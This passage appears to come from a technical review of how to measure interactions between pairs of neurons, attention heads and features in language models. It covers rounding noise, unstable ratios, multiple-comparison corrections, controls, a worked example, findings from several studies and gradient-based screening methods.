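Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the mean, so the spread of I across prompts also matters. If its standard deviation is 0.4 and numerical noise accounts for only 0.01 of that, the neurons interact on at least some prompts, whatever the mean. The next step is to find out what those prompts have in common, starting with whether both neurons are active on them.

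### Numerical noise

Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In bf16, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, because 257 rounds to 256 each time. Adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why this matters on GPUs, which add numbers in parallel and not always in the same order.

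The order depends partly on the batch size, the number of prompts that the GPU processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied only the batch size and compared residual-stream vectors at the last prompt token. In bf16, the median change was 1.3% of the vector's length in Llama-3.1-8B, 1.0% in Qwen3-8B and 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B. One neuron's output can easily be smaller than that. In fp16, which has three more bits of precision, the changes in Llama and Qwen were about eight times smaller. In 32-bit precision (fp32), at least 99.9% of the vectors in these two models were bit-for-bit identical. But fp16 failed in Gemma-3-4B, where some values exceeded its range and the later layers produced no valid numbers.

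Rounding also limits how finely the logits can vary. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so the difference between two logits of that size can change only in steps of 0.125. A neuron with a true effect of 0.03 will measure as 0 or 0.125. The steps are about 0.016 in fp16 and 0.000002 in fp32.

Noise affects the interaction I more than a single loss, because I combines four runs and a loss compares only two. If each run has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a loss has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ, and the error in I has a standard deviation of 2σ. The interaction is also often smaller than the loss, which makes its relative error larger still.

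The simplest remedy is to use fp32 and the same batch size for all four runs. We can measure the remaining noise with a sham test, which replaces each activation with the value it already has. The true interaction is then zero, so any measured interaction is noise. The batch size should vary between the sham runs. With Khatri's deterministic software settings, repeated runs at the same batch size gave identical results, but changing the batch size still changed them. A sham test that keeps the batch size fixed can therefore give exactly zero even when the real runs contain rounding errors. Repeating the test on a sample of real pairs at higher precision is a good second check.

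### Why ratios explode

An interaction can be expressed as a share of the joint effect, as *Perturbation Probing* does with the ratio |I| / |D(i,j)|. It tested all 105 pairs of the 15 top-ranked neurons in each of four chat models, using the gap between the logits of refusal words and compliant words as Y.

| Model | Average size of single effects | Ratio, same layer | Ratio, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
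| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

*Perturbation Probing* attributes the enormous interaction ratios of the last two models to noise because the single effects are so small. Noise alone can produce such ratios. Suppose neither neuron has any effect and each of the four runs has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The numerator and denominator are then independent, with standard deviations of 2σ and √2σ. Half of the resulting ratios exceed √2, or about 1.4. Some are huge because the denominator falls close to zero, and the theoretical average is infinite.

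Worse, a perfect AND or OR gate has a ratio of exactly 1, so a ratio near 1 could come from a pair of neurons that depend on each other completely or from a pair that does nothing.

The small ratios for Qwen3-4B also need care, because they include only pairs in which at least one neuron had a single effect above 0.5. This threshold avoids tiny denominators in most cases, but it also excludes an OR pair, whose single effects are both zero. The result shows that the effects of strong neurons in this model nearly add, but it doesn't tell us about pairs in which each neuron can compensate for the loss of the other.

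Wu and colleagues had the same problem with a different ratio. They divided the gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's by the full model's behaviour. On one prompt, this score was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to around 80 for some larger circuits. The extreme scores came mostly from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero, even though the gap itself tended to be smaller on those prompts.

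The interaction I is best reported in logits, alongside the noise level and the three losses. If readers need a percentage, dividing the average I by the average joint loss is much more stable than averaging per-prompt ratios, provided the average joint loss is well above the noise.

### Searching through many pairs

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true interaction were zero. In a search over all pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small, about 679,000 pairs would pass a threshold of 0.001 even if no two neurons interacted.

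*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that showed how failing to correct for the number of tests can produce false positives. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, and without the correction, some regions seemed to respond. The paper deliberately repeats the error with a BERT language model that has random weights, and some of the model's internal activity appears to track whether film reviews are positive or negative.

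The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, the threshold would have to be about 0.00001 for 4,950 pairs and about 0.00000000007 for all pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small. With thresholds this strict, the test will miss many real interactions.

False-discovery control is usually a better choice. It allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the pairs that pass. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the experimenter picks an acceptable share q, such as 5%, and sorts all N p-values from smallest to largest. The experimenter then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/N, and accepts the first k pairs. With 4,950 pairs, accepting 40 requires the 40th p-value to be at most 40 × 0.05 / 4,950, or about 0.0004, which is 40 times looser than Bonferroni's threshold.

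The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Pairs that share a neuron also share a single-neuron run, so their errors are correlated, some positively and some negatively. Dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is about 9 for 4,950 pairs, makes the guarantee hold under any dependence.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different form of false-discovery control for a similar problem, searching 32,000 learned features for sentiment. It uses "knockoffs", artificial variables that mimic the real ones but carry no extra information about the outcome. The number of knockoffs that pass indicates how many real variables pass by chance.

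Testing only whether an interaction differs from zero is not very useful, because normalisation probably creates a tiny interaction between almost any two neurons that write towards the same logit. With enough prompts, the test will correctly find a nonzero interaction in nearly every pair. Step 1 therefore includes a minimum size. If it is 0.1 logits, the test is whether the whole confidence interval lies above +0.1 or below −0.1.

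Searching many pairs also inflates the largest estimates. If none of the 4,950 pairs interacts and each average has a standard error of 0.05, the largest average will still be about 0.19 in absolute value. Testing the selected pairs again on held-out prompts gives an unbiased estimate for each, and any correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only those pairs. Given what Wu and colleagues found, the held-out set should consist of whole templates that were not used in the selection.

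### Controls

An interaction can be real but no larger than is typical for similar neurons. Neurons that move the residual stream a long way tend to have larger interactions with everything, so a candidate pair should be compared with random pairs from the same layers whose neurons have similar single effects. For a suspected OR pair, matching on single effects isn't enough, because most neurons have almost no effect alone and many of them are idle. It is better to also match on how far each perturbation moves the stream, |Δa|‖w‖, to exclude idle neurons from the comparison.

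It also helps to keep i and replace j with random neurons from j's layer, and then do the reverse. If i has much the same interaction with all of them, the interaction isn't specific to j. Ablating i may just have made the model more sensitive to everything. *Perturbation Probing* uses random neurons as a control for ablating groups of 50, but reports no interactions for random pairs, so it is hard to tell whether its interactions between top-ranked neurons are larger than usual for their layers.

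*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. A random transformer will still show interactions, because it has normalisation, attention and nonlinear activation functions. The comparison can show whether training made interactions of a given size more common, but not whether a particular pair's measured interaction is real.

The remaining controls change how the interaction is measured. The interaction should at least keep its sign under a second type of ablation and on a second output scale. For neurons in different layers, one version of the test should use shifts instead of ablations, to rule out a purely linear chain.

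### A grid of strengths

The three-by-three grid described earlier can show that an interaction is uneven. Testing five values for each neuron takes 25 runs per prompt and gives 16 cells, each with its own interaction, which is enough to see a pattern.

The pattern across cells gives some evidence about the mechanism. If Y depends on the product of the two activations, all cells are equal. If a later neuron has a threshold on the sum of the two, the interaction is concentrated in a diagonal band where the sum crosses the threshold. If Y falls from one plateau to another, two adjacent bands appear with opposite signs. These bands can cancel in the total, so replacing both neurons fully can show no interaction even though the surface in between is strongly curved.

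When i and j are in different layers, changing i would normally change j too, which would mix j's response into the grid's measurements. Holding j at its assigned value in every run, including its original value in the first column, prevents this, so the grid shows only the curvature term.

### One pair from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, neuron i in layer 12 and neuron j in layer 15 come from a shortlist of 100. Y is the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and the replacement activations come from matched prompts. Before the search, the experimenters set 0.2 logits as the smallest interaction of interest. The first pass uses six prompts.

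| Prompt | Y, neither | Y, i replaced | Y, j replaced | Y, both | D(i) | D(j) | D(i,j) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | +0.9 |
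| 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.8 |

The mean of I is 0.80 and its standard deviation is 0.37, which gives a standard error of 0.15 and an interval from 0.41 to 1.19. The p-value is about 0.003. For a single planned test, this would be good evidence. In a search over 4,950 pairs, it only makes the pair a candidate, because about 17 pairs would have p-values this low by chance. The pair would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure only if more than 300 pairs had p-values this low.

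Prompt 4 appears to be an exception because neuron i is almost inactive there, as the recorded activations show. Replacing i therefore changes nothing, and j supports the answer alone, which is also why j's own loss is 1.2 on this prompt and at most 0.4 on the others.

The experimenters test the pair on 20 held-out templates. The template averages have a mean of +0.62, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.75. The drop from 0.80 is expected after selection, and the whole interval is above 0.2. Sham tests in fp32 never give more than 0.001. Among 200 random pairs from the same layers that move the stream equally far, the largest mean interaction is 0.09, and neither i nor j exceeds 0.11 with random partners. The pair's interaction is +0.71 with zero ablation and +0.59 when measured using the log-odds of the right answer against all other tokens.

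Since the neurons are in different layers, part of the interaction could be a chain term. On prompt 1, replacing i while holding j at its original activation lowers Y to 3.2, compared with 3.9 when j is free to respond. The chain term is therefore 3.9 − 3.2 = +0.7. Neuron j becomes more active when i is gone and makes up for most of the loss. This isn't erasure, because j supports the right answer on every prompt. The remaining +0.3 is curvature, and a three-by-three grid on the same prompt shows where it comes from:

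| Y, with j held | j original | j halfway | j replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| i original | 4.10 | 3.95 | 3.80 |
| i halfway | 3.65 | 3.50 | 3.35 |
| i replaced | 3.20 | 3.05 | 2.60 |

Three of the four cells have an interaction of exactly zero. The entire +0.3 interaction is in the bottom-right cell, where both neurons are more than halfway to their replacement values, which suggests a threshold. Small perturbations would have missed this interaction. Replacing the ablations with shifts of the same size on the held-out templates gives +0.21 ± 0.04, so some nonlinearity after j contributes on other prompts too.

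On prompts like these, replacing both neurons lowers the output by about 0.6 logits more than the sum of the drops from replacing each one alone. Neuron j acts as a partial backup for i. On prompt 1, most of this extra drop comes from j's response to the replacement of i, which a linear network could also produce. The rest appears only when both neurons are mostly replaced.

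## What pairwise experiments have found

Few researchers have run pairwise tests on individual neurons. Apart from the work on the six-neuron "an" community, *Perturbation Probing* seems to be the only study from 2025 or 2026 that did so in a language model. Other researchers tested whole MLP blocks, attention heads or learned features. Their conclusions range from near-additivity to universal redundancy, partly because they tested different units and reported their results differently.

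### Neurons

The main test in *Perturbation Probing*, introduced in the previous section, covered all 105 pairs of the top 15 refusal-related neurons in each of four chat models. It ablated a neuron by setting its output weights to zero, so the neuron wrote nothing at any token position. The results for two of the models were mostly noise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction averaged 6.4% of the joint loss within a layer and 25.9% across layers. *Perturbation Probing* cites this fourfold gap as confirmation that effects within a layer add exactly.

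Neurons in the same layer can still interact through later parts of the model, but this test had little chance of detecting such interactions. Seven of the 15 Llama neurons are in the model's last layer (layer 31, counting from 0), and they form 21 same-layer pairs. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that layer, so no later attention head or neuron could combine these neurons' effects. Similarly, six of the top 15 neurons in the published ranking for Qwen3-4B are in its last layer, and they form 15 of the 18 same-layer pairs.

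The comparison therefore confounds whether the neurons share a layer with how much of the model comes after them. Two neurons in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B also share a layer, but the 21 layers after it could make them interact. Testing pairs from the middle of the model would separate the two explanations.

The final normalisation alone seems unlikely to produce 6.4%. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 100), Y is its first entry divided by its length, and each of two neurons writes (1, 5). Ablating one neuron shortens the stream by about 5% and lowers Y by 0.00519. Ablating both lowers Y by 0.01096, so I is 5.3% of the joint loss. For two similar neurons with small outputs, this ratio is roughly the fraction by which one of them changes the normalisation scale. A ratio of 6.4% would then need a change of about 6%, which seems large for one of the 14,336 neurons in a layer.

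Noise might explain part of the same-layer interactions. The single effects in Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.186 logits, so a typical joint loss would be about 0.37, and 6.4% of that is about 0.02. *Perturbation Probing* treats effects below 0.07 as noise in two of the other models. The same-layer interactions are clearly small, but we can't tell from the data whether they are exactly zero. By the same rough calculation, the cross-layer interactions are about 0.1 logits. These include the chain term, so a linear network could produce them too.

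The paper's other test covered 184 cross-layer pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 of the 156 cross-layer pairs among the top 20 neurons in Qwen3-4B. The largest interactions were between neurons one or two layers apart and close to the output, such as layers 26 and 27 in Llama or 34 and 35 in Qwen. This could reflect one neuron directly affecting the next, but nearly all the top-ranked neurons are in late layers, so many of the tested pairs would be close together anyway.

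*Perturbation Probing* takes the weak correlations from this test, 0.20 and 0.18, as a sign that the interactions are incoherent. The cancellation problem described earlier weakens this inference, and so does the sample of only 16 prompts. With so few prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% interval from about −0.33 to +0.63, so the true correlation could be fairly strong. The paper also uses the Llama-3.2-3B test to rule out direct coupling between MLP layers as the cause of the 25.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, but I don't think a weak correlation in one model can rule out that cause in another.

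### Whole MLP blocks

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) is the original study of the year-completion task, in which GPT-2 small continues sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Hanna and colleagues multiplied the output of each neuron in MLP10 by the unembedding matrix to see which years it promotes. No single neuron separated later years from earlier ones, but the sum of the top ten did so imperfectly.

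This result shows that the neurons' direct contributions complement each other, but not whether their full effects add. The method skips every component after MLP10, including the final normalisation, and multiplies by a matrix. Because this is linear, the measured contributions would add even if the full effects did not. Testing the full effects would require ablating the neurons separately and together.

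Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested pairs of whole blocks in the experiments on MLP0 to MLP3 described earlier. Y was the average logit of the later two-digit years minus the average logit of the others. Under mean ablation, only two of the six pairs had a positive interaction: MLP1 with MLP2 (+0.216) and MLP2 with MLP3 (+0.134). Ablating MLP1 lowers Y by 0.374 on its own and by 0.590 when MLP2 is already ablated. For MLP2, the drop grows from 0.517 to 0.733 when MLP1 is already ablated.

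All six pairs are in different layers, so a linear network could produce an interaction of either sign. According to Hanna and colleagues, each early block relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 doesn't rely on MLP1. If that is right, there is little or no chain term between MLP1 and MLP2, and their positive interaction must come mostly from a nonlinearity later in the model. This argument doesn't apply to MLP2 and MLP3, because MLP3 does rely on MLP2. For that pair, either MLP2 normally reduces the useful part of MLP3's output, or a positive curvature term outweighs a negative chain term. Holding the later block fixed while ablating the earlier one would settle both cases.

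These results provide little information about individual neurons. Each block has 3,072 neurons, so two blocks contain about 9.4 million pairs with one neuron from each block. An interaction of +0.216 could come from a few strong pairs, millions of weak ones, or larger groups of neurons.

### Attention heads

The most detailed pairwise results come from the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reused the resampling and 1,000 prompt pairs from their comparison of noising and denoising. They focused on four "S-inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8, which steer later heads away from the repeated name.

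The S-inhibition heads are the later heads in the 36 pairs described earlier, and all of them interact negatively with the nine heads that detect the repetition. The largest of these interactions is between L5H5 and L8H6. The S-inhibition heads also feed two later heads that lower the correct name's lead, and all eight of those pairs interact positively, from +0.112 to +0.630. Ablating L8H6 roughly halves the effect of both later heads, from −1.25 to −0.62 for L10H7 and from −0.83 to −0.41 for L11H10.

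A linear chain could explain the signs of all 44 interactions, because it makes I negative when the path through the later head helps the model and positive when that path hurts the model. The signs therefore don't show whether the heads combine nonlinearly.

Two other pairs do interact nonlinearly. L9H9, which writes the correct name, is in the same layer as L9H7 and L9H0, so none of these heads receives another's output. Yet L9H9's interaction is +0.040 ± 0.004 with L9H7 and −0.014 ± 0.003 with L9H0. In size, these are about 6% and 5% of the joint losses, close to the 6.4% for same-layer neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The argument that effects within a layer add exactly would apply equally to heads, so these interactions contradict it.

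#### Backups that don't back up the expected heads

Kevin Wang and colleagues, who first mapped this circuit, labelled eight heads as backups for the three name-writing heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each one matters before and after ablating those three:

| Head | Behaviour according to Wang and colleagues | Loss, others intact | Loss, name-writing heads ablated | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
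| L10H10 | Like a name-writing head | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name-writing head | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name-writing head | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name-writing head | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Attends equally to both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Attends equally to both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the repeated name and writes against it | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
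| L11H2 | Promotes the repeated name | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave most like the name-writing heads barely respond when the name-writing heads are ablated. L11H2 is the strongest backup, and together with L10H2 it accounts for about four fifths of the total across the eight interactions. A linear network could produce even L11H2's change of sign, if ablating the earlier heads changes L11H2's input enough to reverse what it writes.

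The group may still contain backups. Ablating all eleven heads together did almost twice as much damage as the single ablations combined, whereas Gong and colleagues found that ablating a random set of the same size was roughly additive. But similar behaviour is a poor guide to which heads compensate. The labels are also based on a different measure from the table, because Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and selected heads by their direct effect on the logits after the knockout, whereas the table shows the total loss under resampling.

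A head's interactions with single heads don't add up to its interaction with a group. L10H10 has an interaction of +0.050 with L9H9, but about zero with the three name-writing heads together. L9H9 has an interaction of +2.281 with the rest of the model, but its pairwise interactions with the eight backups total only +0.315, or 14% of that. A large gap between noising and denoising can therefore lead to a long search for partners that each matter very little.

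### Learned features in a single-cell model

The strongest claim of redundancy comes from Geneformer, the transformer trained on gene-expression data. Kendiukhov used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the residual stream as a small number of active features chosen from thousands. An earlier test of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway had given a median ratio of 0.74, where the ratio is

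|d(A and B ablated)| / (|d(A ablated)| + |d(B ablated)|)

and d is Cohen's d, the average change in a later feature divided by a standard deviation. Kendiukhov then tested eight groups of three features, setting them to zero in every combination in 200 cells. Seven groups came from single pathways and one combined two. The outputs were features in layer 17, so this experiment has thousands of output measures rather than one. The average three-way ratio was 0.59 for the groups from a single pathway. Across 5,000 combinations of a group and a later feature, 94.1% were subadditive, 5.8% additive and only 0.14% (seven cases) superadditive.

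If all the effects have the same sign and the standard deviation is fixed, this ratio equals 1 + I/(D(A) + D(B)). A ratio of 0.74 then means that I is negative, with a magnitude about a quarter of the summed single losses. There are at least three reasons to doubt that this shows redundancy.

First, the ratio uses absolute values. If A raises a later feature by 1, B lowers it by 0.5, and the effects add exactly, the joint effect is 0.5 and the ratio is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. The test would count this as strongly subadditive even though the interaction I is zero. Additive effects can never push the ratio above 1, so opposite signs make the results look more subadditive.

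Second, every group contained one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so every pair could have a chain term. Another study of the same model suggests that such chains are common. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 120 features and found 52,116 significant effects on later features. In 80.1% of these, removing the earlier feature reduced the later one's activation. As with the attention heads, such chains would tend to make I negative even if neither feature could replace the other.

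Third, the result may depend on which standard deviation the study used to calculate Cohen's d, which the methods section doesn't specify. If it used the spread of the change across cells, additive effects would look subadditive. Suppose two features cause changes with the same average μ and the same standard deviation σ, and the changes vary independently between cells. Together, they cause an average change of 2μ with a standard deviation of σ√2, so d rises by a factor of only √2 and the ratio is √2/2 ≈ 0.71. For three features, it is √3/3 ≈ 0.58. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. This may be a coincidence, and real effects wouldn't be exactly equal or independent. Repeating the analysis with average changes instead of Cohen's d would show how much of the pattern remains.

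Kendiukhov also concludes that redundancy deepens as the number of features grows, because the ratio falls from about 0.75 for pairs to 0.59 for groups of three. But pairwise interactions alone would make it fall further. If each single effect is 1, a ratio of 0.75 gives each pair a joint effect of 1.5, so I = −0.5. With three such pairs and no higher-order interaction (the part of a group's effect that single effects and pairs don't explain), the joint effect of all three features would be 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, a ratio of 0.50. The observed ratio of 0.59 corresponds to a joint effect of about 1.78. Taken at face value, this implies a positive higher-order interaction of about +0.28, which partly offsets the pairwise overlap.

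### Why the findings differ

The studies report their results as different ratios, so the same pair can look very different from one paper to the next. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) uses a third ratio, the size of I divided by the sum of the sizes of the single losses. It zero-ablated three pairs, each consisting of one attention head and one MLP block in different layers.

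| Pair | D(i), D(j), D(i,j) | Size of I ÷ joint loss (neurons) | Size of I ÷ summed single losses (heads with MLPs) | Joint ÷ summed single losses (Geneformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, same sign | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive, opposite signs | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| AND gate | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR gate | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

The next table uses the first ratio throughout to make the main findings easier to compare. For the GPT-2 results, this is the average interaction divided by the average joint loss. The Geneformer figure is converted from 0.74, so all the doubts about that value also apply to it.

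| Units | Ablation | Pairs | Sign of I | Size of I ÷ joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B neurons, same layer | Zero | Up to 18 | Not reported | 0.020 |
| Qwen3-4B neurons, different layers | Zero | Up to 87 | Not reported | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons, same layer | Zero | At least 21 | Not reported | 0.064 |
| Llama-3.1-8B neurons, different layers | Zero | At most 84 | Not reported | 0.259 |
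| GPT-2 heads, L9H9 with L9H7 and L9H0 | Resample | 2 | One of each | 0.05–0.06 |
| GPT-2 heads, repetition detectors with S-inhibition heads | Resample | 36 | All negative | Median 0.06, range 0.01–0.28 |
| GPT-2 blocks, MLP1 with MLP2 | Mean | 1 | Positive | 0.20 |
| Geneformer features | Zero | 20 | Negative | 0.35 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues present the 36 pairs of heads as a clear case of serial dependency, while *Perturbation Probing* presents its same-layer neurons as independent, but the typical interaction is about 6% of the joint loss in both cases. The heads' interactions all have the same sign, and they are easier to distinguish from zero because the experiment used 1,000 prompt pairs. A small interaction can be real but unimportant for predicting the effect of an ablation.

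The choice of units probably explains much of the remaining variation. *Perturbation Probing* ranks neurons by multiplying how directly a neuron's output direction favours refusal words over compliant ones by how much its activation changes when a harmful keyword is misspelled. This favours neurons that affect the answer directly, so later components have less opportunity to combine their effects. A neuron that matters mainly through its effect on later neurons would rank low. The studies of heads and features instead chose units already known or expected to work together. None of these experiments tested a random sample of neuron pairs, so we don't know how large a typical interaction is.

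Larger perturbations also tend to make units look less additive. The largest test supports this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided GPT-2 small's 144 heads into the 26 in the known circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the circuit lowered the score by 4.75 and ablating the other heads lowered it by 1.44, but ablating all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The interaction was −2.52, or 68% of the joint drop. With the circuit gone, the remaining heads pushed the model towards the wrong name, so removing them improved the score by 1.08. Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, because the neurons in Qwen3-4B had larger single effects but smaller relative interactions than those in Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen average excluded weak pairs, which may account for part of that difference.

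The choice of output measure can also change the conclusion. Cohen's d may make additive effects look subadditive, while the KL divergence used for the "an" community makes similar additive effects look superadditive. The neuron tests and the GPT-2 experiments use logits, which avoids both problems.

Ablation adds a chain term to every cross-layer result in the table, and none of these studies measured it separately. It could account for much of the difference between 6.4% and 25.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, and for the negative interactions in GPT-2 and Geneformer. The two same-layer pairs of heads have no chain term, so they are the clearest evidence of nonlinearity here, even though their interactions are only 0.040 and −0.014 logits.

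## Choosing which pairs to test first

Testing every pair of neurons in a model like Llama-3.1-8B would take years, so experimenters need a screening score, a quick estimate for ranking pairs before testing them directly. Screening scores differ in how much compute they require and, more importantly, in which pairs they miss.

| Screening score | Cost per prompt for n neurons | Pairs it ranks highly | Pairs it misses |
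|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | n runs, or one backward pass | Both neurons matter alone | Backups and silent neurons |
| Mixed second derivatives | n Hessian-vector products | Smooth interactions near the unperturbed state | Interactions that need a threshold to be crossed |
| Weights | No runs | One neuron writes directly to the other | Links through attention, normalisation or other neurons |
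| Co-attribution | One backward pass, on very many prompts | Both neurons matter on the same prompts | Fully dormant backups |
| Anchored rescans | About n runs for each anchor | Any partner of the anchor | Pairs that don't include an anchor |

### Large single effects

The crudest screen ranks neurons by their single losses and tests every pair among the top few dozen. Measuring the losses takes n runs per prompt. Attribution patching estimates them from the slope of Y instead:

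D(i) ≈ −Δa_i · ∂Y/∂a_i

If Y rises by 0.5 logits per unit of activation and the ablation lowers the activation by 2, the estimated drop in Y is 1 logit. One backward pass gives the slope for every neuron at every token position, so estimating all the effects takes two forward runs (one on the prompt and one on the prompt that supplies the replacement values) and one backward pass. Measuring the effects directly would take a separate run for each activation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

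They use the estimates only to set the order of testing, then measure the actual effect of replacing the top-ranked activations. This exposes overestimates, but a neuron whose estimate was too low never gets tested, so their improved method, AtP\*, targets two causes of underestimates.

The first is saturation, where an attention weight can be so close to 1 that a small change to the query has no effect, although the full replacement would change the weight completely. AtP\* recalculates the attention softmax with the replaced query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. This corrects the estimates for queries and keys, but not for an upstream MLP neuron that acts through a saturated weight.

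The second is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises Y by 5.0 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the estimate of the indirect part is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.05 instead of 0.5. AtP\* uses a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocks the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. GradDrop helped most with three neurons in Pythia-12B, two of which had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The separate estimates could also help in a search for pairs. If blocking layer 20 changes a neuron's estimate a lot, much of its effect passes through layer 20, so that layer is a sensible place to look for a partner.

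Kramár and colleagues also put an upper bound on the effects that AtP\* might have missed. They replace random subsets of activations and compare the average effect of subsets that contain a given neuron with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test converts the difference into an upper limit on that neuron's effect. The highest limit among neurons ranked outside the top 1,024, for example, is an upper bound on the effect of any one of those neurons.

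The bound covers single effects only, and it assumes that effects roughly add. If each subset includes every neuron with probability p, and all interactions are pairwise, the average difference for neuron i is

D(i) + p × (the sum of I(i,j) over all other neurons j)

With p = 0.05, a neuron with a loss of 0.5 and interactions that total −10 would appear to have no effect. So the bound is least reliable for neurons that interact a lot.

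Gradient screens can work well on neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a variant called RelP on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. In the backward pass, RelP treats the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside each neuron's gate as constants, and halves the gradient wherever two quantities are multiplied. It needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between two activations, needed ten in the version the paper tested.

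Keeping about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, and setting the other MLP neurons to their means preserved the behaviour almost perfectly. Ablating those 200 instead removed nearly all of it. The second result matters more here because it suggests that no backup outside the shortlist could take over. However, that result comes from simple template sentences, and 200 neurons still leave 19,900 pairs to test.

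For other behaviours, the shortlist may well leave out the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues used AtP\*'s GradDrop step to rank GPT-2 small's heads on the Mary-and-John task, none of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight. A better gradient estimate can't solve this, because the true loss from perturbing a dormant backup alone is also zero.

### Mixed second derivatives

For small perturbations, the curvature formula gives a score for the pair itself:

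I(i,j) ≈ −Δa_i Δa_j · ∂²Y/∂a_i∂a_j

A Hessian-vector product computes a whole row of these mixed second derivatives at once:

1. Run the model and compute the slope of Y with respect to all n activations, keeping a record of how the backward pass arrived at those slopes.
2. Choose a neuron i, multiply its slope by Δa_i, and run a second backward pass through the recorded calculation. This gives Δa_i · ∂²Y/∂a_i∂a_j for every neuron j.
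3. Multiply each result by −Δa_j.

So n products cover all n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each pair (i, j) gets two values, one from i's product and one from j's. These should be equal, so comparing them is a useful check on the code.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that one product takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward runs. By that rule, at 1,000 runs per second, products for all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 46 minutes per prompt, compared with 3.3 years for the direct pair tests.

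Hessian-vector products with random signs can show which neurons are worth a separate product. Each product combines all the Δa_i, with a random sign on every one. For each neuron j, the result is the sum of its second derivatives with all neurons i, each multiplied by ±Δa_i. Averaged over many random draws, the square of this sum approaches the sum of the squared terms, so positive and negative interactions don't cancel. A few dozen products therefore give a rough measure of how strongly each neuron interacts with all the others, although this measure also includes the neuron's second derivative with itself.

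For neurons in different layers, this score leaves out the chain term, which the single-neuron sweeps can estimate.

#### A correction for single effects

Zhang and Wang use Hessian-vector products to correct single effects, not to find interacting pairs. For one component whose activation changes by δ, they estimate

change in Y ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient and H contains the second derivatives with respect to that component alone. For a neuron, H is a single number, the curvature of Y in the neuron's own activation. They set the terms between components aside and say that measuring them would take on the order of n² products. That is true if every pair gets a separate product. But if the calculation tracks all n activations together, each product already contains one neuron's terms with all the others, and n products are enough.

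Their results still help us judge how far to trust second derivatives. For the five components with the largest true effects, the table shows the average error as a share of the range of true effects. The five-step version divides the perturbation into five parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each.

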